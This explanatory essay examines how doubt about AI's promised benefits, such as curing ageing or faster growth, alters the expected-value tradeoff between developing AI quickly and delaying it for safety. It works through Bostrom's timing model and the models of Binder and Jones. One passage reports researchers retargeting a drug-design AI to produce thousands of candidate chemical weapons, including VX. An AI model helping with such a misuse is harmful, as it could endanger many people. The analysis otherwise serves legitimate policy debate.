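# How doubts about AI's promised benefits change the case for developing it quickly

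## How the case for speed is calculated and where doubt about benefits enters

The main argument for developing artificial intelligence (AI) quickly is the cost of delay, meaning the benefits people lose when a technology arrives later than it could have. Some researchers expect transformative AI, which could change the economy or science on the scale of the industrial revolution, and some expect superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. If such systems could cure most diseases, each year of delay would mean more deaths that the cures could have prevented.

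The main argument for waiting is catastrophe risk, the probability that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. A slower pace gives researchers time to reduce that probability. The standard way to compare this argument with the case for speed is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

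The promised benefits may fall short, though people who make this comparison often take them at face value. Advocates may exaggerate, promising fifty extra years of life from a therapy that adds five. The promise may also be infeasible. Ageing, for example, may have no cure that any amount of intelligence could find. Or a therapy may work but never get to most patients. Price, regulation or a shortage of clinics can limit a benefit's reach, which is the share of it that gets to the people its advocates promised it to.

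Only some doubts about AI's promised benefits weaken the case for developing it quickly. Under a wide range of assumptions, even a severe doubt does not change the choice of how fast to proceed.

### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its modern form in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposed that humanity would one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, with its roughly 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star might run 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated lives per century. Each second of delay would then lose about 10²⁹ potential lives. A reader who rejects simulated people can assume ten billion biological humans per star, and the loss is still above 10¹³ lives a second. Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend on which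 estimate is right, although they differ by sixteen orders of magnitude.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed for someone who wants the greatest total welfare, including that of people not yet born. Numbers like these favour faster technology only when taken alone. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the potential value, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he judged that cutting existential risk (his term for extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the online entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers tend to use that phrase for the loss from extinction, though Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

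Speed matters again on a person-affecting view, which counts only people alive now and those who will exist whatever anyone decides. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short existing lives, by an average of about 40 years each in Bostrom's estimate. Delay is also bad, because people alive today may die before the technology that could have saved them arrives. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and he gave no general answer. Most current arguments about AI's pace start from this view. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) does too, and it develops the tradeoff into a full model.

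### The comparison as a formula

Suppose a developer can launch a powerful AI system now or a year from now. Launching now carries some chance of killing everyone, and a year of safety research lowers that chance by an amount r. Let E be the value people already have, measured as the years of life they can expect without the new system. Let F be the promised future value, and x the share of the promise that materialises. A catastrophe destroys E + xF, so a year of waiting gains r(E + xF). The wait also costs something. Call the promised value lost by waiting a year B; since only a share x of the promise was ever going to materialise, the real loss is xB. A year's delay is better when

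r(E + xF) > xB

The value of x is the product of three estimates, one for each doubt. Someone might give a cure for ageing an even chance of being feasible, expect it to deliver half of what its advocates claim, and guess that it will reach 40 per cent of people. None of these estimates is extreme, but together they make x equal to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1, which is a 90 per cent discount for doubt.

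An example with illustrative numbers shows the effect of x. E is 40 life-years per person, F is 1,000 life-years per person, and r is 0.02, so a year of waiting removes two percentage points of extinction risk. If 2.5 per cent of people die during that year and each loses the promised 1,000 years, B is 25 life-years per person.

| Share of the promise that materialises (x) | Gain from waiting, r(E + xF) | Cost of waiting, xB | Better choice | Value of r at which the two sides balance |
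|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 25 | speed | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 12.5 | speed | 2.3% |
| 0.16 | 4.0 | 4.0 | neither | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | delay | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.25 | delay | 0.5% |

If AI delivers all of its promised benefits, developing it quickly is better than delaying, by 25 to 20.8. If it delivers only a tenth of them, delaying is better, by 2.8 to 2.5. The two options are equal when the share of the promised benefits that AI delivers is x = rE/(B − rF), which here is 0.8/5, or 0.16.

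The switch happens because E does not depend on x. Consider a woman who dies of heart failure during the year of waiting. She loses the promised thousand years, if they were ever coming, but no ordinary years, because without AI she would have died that year anyway. Someone who dies in an AI catastrophe loses both the promised years and the ordinary decades ahead. Doubt about the promise therefore shrinks the woman's entire loss but only part of the catastrophe victim's. As x falls towards zero, the loss from waiting does too, and the gain from waiting approaches rE, which is 0.8 of a year per person in the example.

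Doubt about benefits matters less in practice than the two headline results suggest. The last column of the table shows how much risk a year's delay must remove to be worthwhile. A 90 per cent discount for doubt lowers that threshold from 2.4 per cent to 1.8. Someone who thinks a year's delay removes five percentage points of extinction risk should favour delay whether or not the promises are inflated, while someone who thinks it removes a tenth of a point should favour speed unless x is below about 0.002. Doubt about benefits changes the choice only for estimates between these two. It lowers the threshold much only once xF is comparable with E, which takes a lot of doubt when F is twenty-five times E.

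The band does lie in a region that people take seriously. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent came out as a rational gamble for humanity. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work.)

This kind of doubt does not affect Bostrom's original argument, which counts all future people. In that argument, F is a billion years or more of value and B is a single year of it. E is negligible, and x appears on both sides and cancels, so delay is better whenever it removes more than about one part in a billion of the risk.

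The formula's simplifications don't all favour the same side. It counts everyone who dies during the wait as losing the promised benefits, though they lose them only if the launch would have gone well, and this favours speed a little. The 2.5 per cent annual death rate favours speed much more. It follows from assuming a constant death rate and 40 remaining years of life, but by Bostrom's own count about 170,000 people die each day, or less than 1 per cent of the world's population in a year. If B were 8 instead of 25 and everything else stayed the same, the formula would favour delay at every value of x. The formula also applies no time discounting, which would give less weight to later benefits, and it leaves out option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

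### Doubting the benefit and doubting the technology

"AI is overhyped" can mean two quite different things, and only one of them affects the comparison in the way just described.

A person may think that AI systems will become as capable as their developers expect, but that hospitals will adopt new treatments slowly or patents will keep prices high. This benefit-only doubt lowers the expected benefit but not the risk, so it lowers x alone and favours delay.

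Another person may think that AI systems will never become very capable. This is shared doubt, because a system too weak to cure ageing is presumably also too weak to end humanity. Suppose this second sceptic thinks AI has only a one-in-four chance of becoming powerful enough to do either. With x at 0.1, the gain from waiting falls from 2.8 to 0.7 and the loss falls from 2.5 to 0.625, because in the other three cases out of four there is no catastrophe to prevent and there are no cures to wait for. Waiting is still better, by the same ratio. Likewise, someone who favours speed because they fully believe in the promised benefits should still favour it after adopting this scepticism, though the stakes are a quarter as large.

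That no longer holds if delay also does harm that doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. Bostrom lists several such harms, among them a control apparatus to enforce a pause and regulation that slows useful applications while doing nothing about the real dangers. Suppose these fixed harms amount to a tenth of a life-year per person. If AI is certain to become powerful, waiting gains 2.8 life-years per person and loses 2.6, so delay is better. If the chance is one in four, waiting gains 0.7 and loses 0.725, so speed is better. The tipping point is a chance of one in three. So someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to become powerful has a reason to oppose a pause, because it would do some harm and probably guard against nothing. Some of the harms people cite are not really fixed, however. Halting AI should damage the economy less if AI was going to disappoint anyway than if it was about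 to transform the economy.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives good reasons to think that benefit and risk rise and fall together in biology and chemistry. It argues that a technology's destructive potential grows with its power. In its most telling example, from 2022, researchers changed an AI system that designed non-toxic drug molecules so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. Because the same capability served both purposes, anyone who doubts that capability has to doubt the risk as well as the benefit.

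The same example also shows that doubt about AI's capabilities can reduce the benefits and the risks unequally. A candidate drug has to pass trials, win approval, go into production and reach a pharmacy. A weapon skips most of those steps, and Hendrycks and colleagues add that biological attacks favour the attacker, since a pathogen can spread before anyone mounts a defence. If harm needs fewer steps than benefit, then some doubts that seem to apply to both apply only to the benefit. The reverse is also possible. A loss of human control might require superintelligence, while much weaker systems might be enough to develop many useful medicines. In that case, doubt about the highest levels of capability would remove more risk than benefit. A sceptic therefore has to say which level of capability is in doubt before anyone can tell whether the doubt removes more benefit or more risk.

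### How large the discount for doubt should be

So far x has been chosen arbitrarily. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised this practice in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He had noticed that people who suspected their own estimates were too optimistic would multiply them by 1, 10 or 20 per cent. He objected that the size of the cut did not depend on how weak the estimate was, how much was known beforehand, or how far the estimate was from what that prior knowledge suggested.

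He proposed shrinkage instead, which means pulling an uncertain estimate towards what comparable cases would suggest, and pulling it further the less reliable it is. His simplest illustration is the site BeerAdvocate, which treated each beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores just under 4, while one with a hundred scores almost 4.9.

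When there are no reviews to count, the weights come from the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The calculation starts with a prior, which is what comparable cases suggest before anyone looks at the particular claim. It then averages the prior and the estimate, weighting each by one divided by its variance. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics for GiveWell. For example, comparable technologies might suggest a gain of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, while an advocate estimates a gain of 10 for a new one, with a standard deviation of 3. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/9, so the combined figure is (1 + 10/9) divided by (1 + 1/9), which is 1.9. This removes most of the promised gain without assuming that the advocate is biased.

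In the earlier example, a gain of 1.9 out of a promised 10 makes x equal to 0.19, and speed comes out narrowly ahead of delay, 4.75 to 4.6. If the advocate's standard deviation is 4 instead of 3, the combined figure falls to about 1.5 and delay comes out narrowly ahead. It is hard to imagine evidence about superintelligence good enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 3 from one of 4.

Shrinkage also exposes a weakness in any flat percentage discount for doubt. An advocate can overcome the discount by promising more. If the promise is ten times larger, so that F is 10,000 years and B is 250, the break-even value of x drops from 0.16 to 0.016. Bostrom's argument for people now alive has this structure. He reasoned that technological forecasts are too unreliable for anyone to put the chance of radical life extension in our time below, say, 1 per cent, and that 1 per cent of an astronomically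 large good could still be astronomical.

In the GiveWell post about charities that work against extinction and a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, Karnofsky replied to arguments of this type that an unreliable estimate deserves less weight the more extravagant it is. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size X is so rough that its standard deviation is also X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01.

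The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments. He agreed that estimates should be adjusted towards a prior and said that he and his colleagues already did so informally, but he objected to the bell curve. He argued that in cases like Pascal's mugging the right prior is neither normal nor log-normal, and he traced the result that bigger claims are worth less to assuming one of those shapes. This seems right. If a few past technologies did vastly more good than the rest, a sensible prior has a long upper tail, and a large promise keeps more of its value after the adjustment, though it would still lose a good part.

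The choice of comparable cases can matter as much as the shape of the curve. Another commenter on the GiveWell post, David Barry, started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved and calculated the expected cost per life saved for a typical charity in that field. He got about $4,500 if charities there vary ten-thousandfold in cost-effectiveness, and $260 if they vary only tenfold.

### Why the chosen option tends to disappoint

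Shrinkage would matter even if everyone estimated honestly, because people act on the estimate that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if a decision-maker ranks options by estimated value and picks the top one, its true value will on average fall short of the estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the top option is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

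Smith and Winkler's illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment shrinks when one option really is better, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for options one unit apart, after a reader found a mistake in their simulation.

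The effect appears wherever people choose options by their results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in A/B tests, the randomised trials that companies run on their products, the experiments that firms pick for launch often have inflated effect estimates. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) finds the same conditions in informal comparisons between funding opportunities. They are also present in arguments about AI, because an advocate of speed can choose among dozens of possible benefits and will naturally lead with the one with the largest estimate.

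*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, argues that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value may well be choosing correctly, even though they expect too much from it. But the choice itself becomes less reliable when some options are much less certain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated thirty charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half had well-grounded estimates, and the other half had speculative ones with errors four times as large. The charity with the highest estimate was a speculative one 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative half saved nearly twice as many lives.

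Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage. In titotal's simulation, this means multiplying the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, after which the choice is right about 75 per cent of the time. The simulation assumes that true effects vary equally widely in both groups, which may not hold for real speculative projects. If their true effects, like their errors, were spread four times as widely as those of the grounded group, the multiplier would be 0.8 for both, and the speculative projects would need no extra penalty.

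For scale, titotal cites GiveWell's treatment of deworming programmes. Their main claimed benefit is higher income, and the evidence for it comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. GiveWell multiplies the estimated income benefit by 0.13. No experiment supports the promise of a thousand extra years of life, and multiplying the promise in the worked example by 0.13 would be enough to make the example favour delay.

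### The same correction for risk

The same reasoning applies to predictions of harm. The estimate of r is also rough, and people who warn about AI also choose among many scenarios, the most alarming of which get the attention. A commenter on the forum version of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that the optimizer's curse applies to AI safety research, whose value is far less certain than that of giving poor people cash.

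Applying the same discount for doubt to both estimates does not restore the original balance. If the promise is cut to a tenth and r stays at 0.02, the gain from waiting is 2.8 and the cost is 2.5, which slightly favors delay. If r is also cut to a tenth, to 0.002, the gain falls to 0.28 while the cost stays at 2.5, which favors speed by almost nine to one. The gain from waiting is reduced twice because doubt about the promise lowers the value a catastrophe would destroy, and doubt about the risk lowers r. These are separate doubts, one about whether cures will arrive and the other about whether waiting makes anyone safer. A shared doubt about how capable AI will become has a different effect, because benefit and risk both depend on that capability.

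A person who shrinks only the benefits will therefore tend to favour delay, while a person who shrinks both may favour speed more strongly, relative to the stakes, than the original enthusiast. The result depends on which cases are treated as comparable for the risk. No past technology has ended humanity, and a prior built on that record pulls r towards zero. Hendrycks and colleagues find the record less reassuring because they attribute humanity's survival of the nuclear age mostly to luck. They cite an incident in October 1962, when the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine had both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo before a third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked the captain out of it. Shrinkage can also raise an estimate, as it should for a developer who puts the risk well below what comparable cases suggest.

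To size the correction properly, an analyst needs to know how much true effects vary and how large the errors in estimates usually are. titotal points out that the ideal source would be a database comparing predicted effects with actual ones, but that where such data exist, the uncertainty is usually small to begin with. No such database can exist yet for superintelligence, but there are records of what people promised from earlier technologies and what those technologies delivered.

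## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper released in early 2026, returns to a tradeoff he had left unresolved in 2003, between deaths from old age and the risk of catastrophe. He now mostly favours speed. However, his model assumes that every launch of superintelligence that doesn't kill people cures them of ageing, an assumption that anyone who doubts the promised benefits will want to change.

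### The surgery analogy and the go/no-go test

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk of death, but success would bring many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die waiting. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom objects that this treats not developing AI as safe, when everyone alive is already on course to die within decades.

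A real heart patient might also survive the operation with arteries as blocked as before, but neither the analogy nor the model includes this outcome.

The calculation counts only people now alive. It also sets aside what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status. He had planned a second analysis that would count future generations, but wrote in the online version of the paper that it might never get done.

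His first model is a go/no-go test, in which the only options are to launch superintelligence today or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (just over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. One divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400, so life expectancy becomes 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it still raises life expectancy whenever

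(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below 97 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the limit rises to 98.6 per cent.

One reader took this to mean that Bostrom finds a 97 per cent risk of extinction acceptable. Bostrom replied that this wording could be highly misleading, because the test only identifies the point at which a launch stops raising life expectancy and leaves out many important considerations. The rest of the paper adds some of them.

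### The best launch date

The most important addition is the option of launching later. The timing model, which Bostrom sets out in an appendix, has three ingredients:

- Before the launch, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year.
- After a successful launch, they die at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400.
- A launch after t years kills everyone with probability p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r measures how fast safety research reduces it. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

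The number of years an average person can then expect to live is

Y(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the ordinary life that people get through before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people still alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

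t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this comes out negative, the best date is today.

The formula amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to a limit of (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) and then launching. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, that limit is 18.6 per cent. A system with a 20 per cent risk today reaches it in about eight months, and one with a 50 per cent risk takes 9.4 years. Slower safety research raises the limit, because each year of waiting reduces the risk by less while people continue to die at the same rate. If the risk falls by only 5 per cent a year, the limit is 32 per cent.

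A selection of Bostrom's results shows how the two inputs interact:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

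(Version 1.0 of the paper prints 14.3 years in the top right cell, apparently by repeating the neighbouring entry for an 80 per cent risk. The formula gives 31.4.)

Long waits make sense in this model only when the risk starts high and safety research is neither very fast nor nearly useless. Very fast research would soon be finished, and waiting for nearly useless research would reduce the risk very little.

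Assuming even longer lives barely changes these results. If a successful launch made people immortal, so that m₁ were zero, the limit would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. Someone who already expects a successful launch to extend life to 1,400 years would therefore have almost no more reason to hurry if the promise were a million years.

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, has the same structure but considers the survival of humanity as a whole rather than of individuals. Humanity faces a small chance of extinction every year from causes such as bioweapons and nuclear war. An aligned superintelligence (one that does what people intend) would end that danger for good, while a misaligned one would kill everyone. The only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching aligned superintelligence. Waiting improves that chance as long as the yearly percentage increase in the probability of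 alignment exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that extinction risk is h and AI risk falls exponentially at rate r, the best moment to launch is when AI risk reaches h/(h + r). With h at 0.1 per cent and r at 10 per cent a year, that is just under 1 per cent. Bostrom's limit is about twenty times higher, mainly because his model uses the death rate of individual people, 2.5 per cent a year, instead of humanity's extinction risk.

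A government that fears for its own survival has a higher h than humanity does, so it should be willing to launch at a higher risk. Binder warned that publishing a new safety technique could therefore make extinction more likely, if it reduced the risk enough to tempt such a government to launch but not enough to make the launch worth the risk for humanity as a whole.

Binder's model gives value only to the good outcome, so doubt about benefits cancels out, as it does in Bostrom's 2003 argument. Bostrom's newer model also counts the 40 ordinary years that a bad launch would destroy, so the doubt affects its result.

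### Impatience, better lives and aversion to risk

Bostrom tests the result by adding three features of ordinary preferences, one on top of another. The case with a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year is useful to follow because it is close to the limit.

Bostrom first adds time discounting at 3 per cent a year, which lengthens the best delay from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33 years lived today, while the 40 ordinary years shrink only to 18, so the first is now less than twice the second instead of 35 times as much. With so little to gain, the best choice at a 50 per cent risk that never falls changes from launching immediately to never launching.

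Next he supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which makes immediate launch the best choice in the example. If the improvement is large enough, time discounting can even start to favour speed, because an impatient person minds waiting for the better life. As with longer lives, though, no improvement in quality makes immediate launch the best choice at every level of risk.

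The last feature is aversion to risk. In the earlier models, a 1,400-year life is worth exactly 35 times a 40-year one, but Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He therefore raises lifespan (adjusted for quality and time discounting) to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Someone with these preferences would want at least a 60 per cent chance of success before betting their life on a doubling. In the example, the best delay becomes 1.1 years.

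### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

These results assume that the system is ready to launch today and that safety research advances at a steady pace. Bostrom's later models drop both assumptions. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and theory, but afterwards they can test AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress at that point, then about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

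In Bostrom's model, the best time to pause is just after AGI arrives, if safety research is most productive then. The best pause lasts from a few months to a few years across a wide range of scenarios. A decision-maker who can also speed up the stage before AGI often should. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would take five years to arrive by default, the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

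Bostrom is wary of turning the phrase into policy. He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that leads are currently a few months at most and that it is unclear who is ahead. A moratorium by one government or an international ban could last longer, but he thinks either might become permanent.

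Doubt about the cures weakens the advice to hurry before pausing, because that advice depends on people dying whom the cures could have saved. It doesn't affect the advice to pause late rather than early, which depends on when safety research is productive.

### If a safe launch brings no cure

The formula for Y(t) multiplies the chance of a safe launch by the full 1,400 years. It has no term for a launch that harms nobody but leaves ageing as it was. To add one, let b be the chance that a safe launch delivers the life extension, and assume that people otherwise have the 40 years they would have had anyway. The average life expectancy after a safe launch is then 1,400b + 40(1 − b), and its reciprocal replaces m₁ in the formulas.

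The table below applies Bostrom's formulas with that one change, a calculation he does not make himself. The last three columns assume that safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, and the two delays are for a system with a 20 per cent risk today.

| Chance that a safe launch brings the cures (b) | Life expectancy after a safe launch | Go/no-go limit | Highest risk at which to launch now | Best delay, no time discounting | Best delay, time discounting at 3% a year |
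|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 years | 97% | 18.6% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.5 | 720 years | 94% | 18.1% | 0.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.1 | 176 years | 77% | 14.8% | 2.8 years | 19.7 years |
| 0.01 | 54 years | 25% | 4.9% | 13.4 years | 40.9 years |

Without time discounting, moderate doubt changes little. A person who gives the cures only an even chance should wait about three months longer than a believer. Even at one chance in ten, the best delay is under three years, because a tenth of 1,400 years is still much more than 40. The delay gets long only when the expected gain shrinks to about the length of an ordinary life. At one chance in a hundred, the expected gain is 13.6 years and the best delay is 13.4 years.

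Time discounting makes the model far more sensitive to doubt. Discounting already cuts the value of the promised life to less than twice that of an ordinary one, so any further reduction has a large effect. A 50% chance of the cures lengthens the best delay from 2.6 years to almost seven, and a 10% chance lengthens it to nearly twenty. Bostrom adjusts for time discounting and the size of the gain separately, and neither adjustment changes the overall picture, but combining them changes it greatly.

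Bostrom's most striking result is also one of the most sensitive to doubts about the promised cures. If safety research achieves nothing, launching is the better choice in his model even at a 95 per cent risk of extinction, since a 5 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 expected years, compared with 40 without a launch. At the same level of risk, never launching becomes the better choice once the chance of the cures falls below about 56 per cent.

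Bostrom considers a smaller benefit once, when he reruns the go/no-go test with a life expectancy of 60 years after the launch, for the case where ageing itself "for some reason" goes untreated. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97 to 33 per cent. He presents this as evidence that even a modest gain can justify a fairly high risk, which is true if the only alternative is never launching. But none of his tables of launch dates uses the 60-year figure. With it, the best delay in the 20 per cent case would be 10.8 years without time discounting, rather than the 8.1 months he reports.

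A bigger promised benefit can offset a fixed b, as it can any flat percentage. If the launch promised a million years of life, the highest risk at which to launch now would be back up to 19.1 per cent, even with b at 0.01.

The table covers doubt about the benefits alone. Doubt about whether the system will be powerful enough either to cure ageing or to kill everyone would not change any of the best launch dates, because the date makes no difference if the system can do neither.

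### If the cures come late

A different doubt is that superintelligence might cure ageing, but only after decades of trials and manufacturing. Bostrom makes a similar point about systems just short of AGI, which he thinks are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly because new medicines must pass "extensive clinical trials" and then take more time to reach the world at scale. In his model of superintelligence itself, however, death rates fall to those of a 20-year-old on the day of launch. A much more capable system might design better drugs and need fewer attempts, but finding out whether a treatment extends human life still takes years.

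In the basic model without time discounting, a lag between launch and the cures matters little, and far less than whether the cures come at all. If the cures arrive 20 years after a safe launch and people die at the ordinary rate until then, about 61 per cent of them live to benefit. Life expectancy at launch falls from 1,400 years to 865, but the highest risk at which it is best to launch now falls only from 18.6 per cent to 18.3. A lag has the same effect as a chance of failure, because people who die before the cures arrive benefit no more than if the cures had never come. The lag would have to be 92 years to weaken the case for speed as much as having only a one-in-ten chance that the cures ever come.

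With time discounting at 3 per cent a year, the same 20-year lag cuts the limit from 15.1 per cent to 7.1 per cent and lengthens the best delay in the example from 2.6 to 9.8 years. Someone who discounts the future gives much less weight to cures 20 years away but still gives full weight to the risk of dying on launch day.

### Objections

The objection that no one values 1,400 years of life at 35 times 40 years has more force when the cures are in doubt. Bostrom's own curve makes the longer life worth about 14 times the shorter one before any time discounting. Using 14 instead of 35 in the go/no-go test lowers the limit only from 97 to 93 per cent if the cures are certain. It lowers the limit from 77 to 56 per cent if the cures have one chance in ten, and from 25 to 11 per cent if they have one chance in a hundred. Bostrom is therefore right that realistic risk aversion doesn't overturn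 the result, provided that the cures are close to certain.

Several readers asked why the model makes so little allowance for other ways of extending life. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source could make the best launch date considerably later. If people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he says, a wait of 50 years might make sense. He works through what would follow from such a breakthrough but never estimates how likely one is. In the online discussion he answered that progress in the field has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counted as another reason to place any pause late. The omission is large, because if ordinary medicine had already halved death rates, the best delay in the 20 per cent case would be 6.6 years without time discounting,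 more than twice the delay that follows from giving the cures one chance in ten.

The model is equally sensitive to its assumed death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, about three times the actual rate by Bostrom's own count of deaths. With the actual rate, the highest risk at which launching immediately is worthwhile in the model falls from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent, even for someone certain that the cures will come.

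The sharpest criticism of the model is that it counts only people now alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this focus uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Haggstrom cares about future generations and thinks many other people do too, but the model leaves that concern out. It also assumes that people want long and pleasant lives and little else. He suspects that an average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life.

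Bostrom's section on concern for others covers only people who are already alive. An old person might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and a young person might want an earlier one to save a grandparent. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel, but nothing comparable offsets concern for people not yet born. To test how much this matters, one reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the 20 per cent case, that sacrifice allows a wait of almost 11 years instead of eight months, which brings the risk of extinction down to about 6 per cent. A mild concern for the future therefore changes the result nearly as much as cutting the chance of the cures from certainty to one in a hundred.

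In the online discussion, Bostrom said that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one component of a more plausible position, worth working out separately, as he did with the impersonal view in earlier papers. He added that voters and governments usually act on an even narrower view, giving little weight to living people in other countries. Haggstrom had anticipated Bostrom's statement that he doesn't hold the view all things considered, and calls it a deniability clause. He thinks Bostrom should answer for which half of the analysis he chose to publish first. Bostrom does state plainly in the paper that the analysis is limited to the person-affecting view and that its results support no particular policy. But he also concludes that surgery is the "appropriate analogy" for building superintelligence, without repeating those qualifications in that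 sentence.

Haggstrom's other main objection is that Bostrom's paper never discusses consent, which a surgeon needs from the patient. He grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and proposes that developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. That majority is harder to find if the benefits may not reach everyone. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, but this is true only if the treatments get to them. Suppose a safe launch gives 1,400 years to one person in ten and changes nothing for the rest. The average life expectancy is again 176 years and the go/no-go limit is again 77 per cent, because the model adds up years regardless of who lives them. But nine people in ten would have 40 years with or without the launch, so any risk from it would leave them worse off.

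## Jones's model of economic growth against extinction risk

Faster economic growth is the other great promise of AI, and people can doubt it separately from the promise of longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version published as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction that growth would justify. Doubts about the promised benefit change his answer far more than they change Bostrom's. In Jones's simplest model, cutting the promised growth from 10 per cent a year to 6 per cent changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to switching the AI off at once.

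### The stopping rule

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) at a rate g and carries a probability d of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT). Let u(c) be the wellbeing a person gets from a year at consumption c, with death counting as zero. The planner chooses T to maximise

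e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of AI costs d × u(c), because with probability d people lose everything they have. It gains g × c × u′(c), which is the extra consumption multiplied by the wellbeing that each extra unit brings. The planner should continue until the cost equals the gain, or

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, so the planner should stop when a year of life is worth g/d years of consumption. It eventually reaches that value as consumption grows, because richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

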